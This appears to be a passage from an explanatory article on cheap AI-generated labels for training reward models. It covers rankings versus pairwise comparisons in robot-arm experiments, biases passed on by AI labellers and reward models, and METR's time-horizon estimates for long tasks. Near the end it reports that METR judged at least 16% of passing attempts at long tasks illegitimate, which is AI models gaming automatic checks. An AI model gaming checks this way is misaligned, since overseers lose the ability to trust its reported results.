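The evaluation probably favours AI labels, because human graders supplied the test's correct answers using the same guidelines as the language model. It measures whether a ranking satisfies those graders, and users may want something else. The experiment also used only one labelling model and only Chinese queries, so the result could change with a stronger labeller.

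### Does ranking several outcomes at once save money?

People find it hard to rank many similar outcomes, but an AI model can do it in one request. Katkuri and colleagues tested whether this improves training. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images, judged which images of a simulated robot arm showed more progress on a task. For rankings, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining option:

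$$P(1\succ2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}} .$$

In the cup example, with rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the chance of choosing C first is 84.4% and the chance of then choosing B over A is 73.1%, so the ranking C, B, A has a probability of 61.7%. With two options, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. Katkuri and colleagues also tried splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting those with the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of five images gives ten pairs.

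The table shows average success rates over five training runs. Cells with three figures give the rates for rankings of three, four and five images.

| Labels | Requests per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison per request | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Comparison after a written analysis | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| Rankings | 728 | 74 / 86 / 81% | 40 / 48 / 54% | 22 / 41 / 26% |
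| Rankings split into pairs | 728 | 83 / 84 / 89% | 44 / 52 / 47% | 36 / 45 / 7% |
| True reward | 0 | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Rankings brought no consistent advantage, although each contained three to ten times as many pairs. The two ways of using rankings differed noticeably only for five images on the button task (26% against 7%), and that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.405). Results varied so much between runs that five runs were enough to detect only large differences.

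Katkuri and colleagues then cut the number of requests on the drawer task to 182, each for a ranking of three images. Success averaged 49% with full rankings and 55% with rankings split into pairs, compared with 89% for 728 single comparisons. Some runs succeeded at least 95% of the time, and others never succeeded. One ranking may replace several comparisons in some runs, but not reliably.

A cheap labeller also has to be capable enough. In preliminary tests with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the labeller, the robot never learned a simple reaching task. Even GPT-5.6 Luna was sensitive to the camera angle, and the researchers chose tasks whose completion is easy to see.

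### Errors that cheap labels pass on

Errors from annotators with different quirks partly cancel, but when one AI model supplies millions of labels, the same quirk affects all of them. The AI labeller in Yu and colleagues' study gave the lowest grade to far fewer documents than people did, so a ranking model trained on its labels would learn the same generous standard. Training on clicks likewise passes on their position bias, and training on automatic checks passes on the flaws in those checks.

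Developers often try to remove errors by keeping only labels that several AI judges agree on. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tested this on corrections of grammatical errors, using three AI judges and four human annotators. Where the human annotators reached a consensus, the AI label matched it in 77.4% of cases when the AI judges were unanimous and 57.9% when they were split. The test had only 100 pairs, so chance could explain the difference. Three judges who each agreed with people 60% of the time and made independent errors would also produce about the same figures. Their unanimous labels would be right 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of the labels kept would still be wrong.

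Paying for better human labels doesn't fully remove a reward model's biases either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) studied ten openly available reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as ambition and competence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words associated with communion, such as warmth and friendship. The difference remained even when the preference data and training method were identical.

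### Tasks that take a day or more

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's original tasks doubled every four months. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon would grow to 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, within a year. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026 and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

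The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra notes that METR often has to estimate how long people need for the longest tasks because nobody has timed them. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), changing how the analysis handles human completion times altered the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour estimate could mean a true horizon of about 5 or 28 hours.

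Long tasks make outcome labels less informative. Suppose a task succeeds only if all 200 decisions in it are right, and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. About 13% of its attempts succeed, and a failed attempt contains about two bad decisions and 198 good ones. Training with a single outcome label penalises all 200, so it takes many attempts to find out which decisions were bad. Some outcomes, such as whether a research direction was worth pursuing, also take months to appear, even though AI systems may work faster than people.

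Automatic checks also become harder to trust. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR reviewed passing attempts at tasks longer than 8 hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. The horizons may also be a poor guide to work without a clear check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 and 41 times longer than those the companies observed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

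On other tasks, someone has to judge the result, and few people may be able to. METR's own staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. An ordinary annotator might have missed the problems. AI judges can't yet replace skilled people on every task, since models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The cost of an expert demonstration grows in direct proportion to the length of the task. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over $1 million. Recordings of these attempts could serve as 100 demonstrations, at about $10,000 each. The 100 hours that produced 400 written answers would produce only three of these demonstrations.

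Even at that price, the demonstrations may be too poor to learn from. No human attempt succeeded on some of METR's tasks. Imitating the available experts could make a model worse if it already outperforms them. Comparisons can help for longer, because people can often recognise better work than they can produce, but only while they understand the work well enough to see what makes it better.

Dividing a long task into parts could make labels cheaper and quicker. Cotra points out that month-long software projects usually break down into smaller pieces, and each piece could be checked separately. Each label would arrive sooner and cover fewer decisions. But Cotra suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months, and someone would still have to judge whether the pieces work together.
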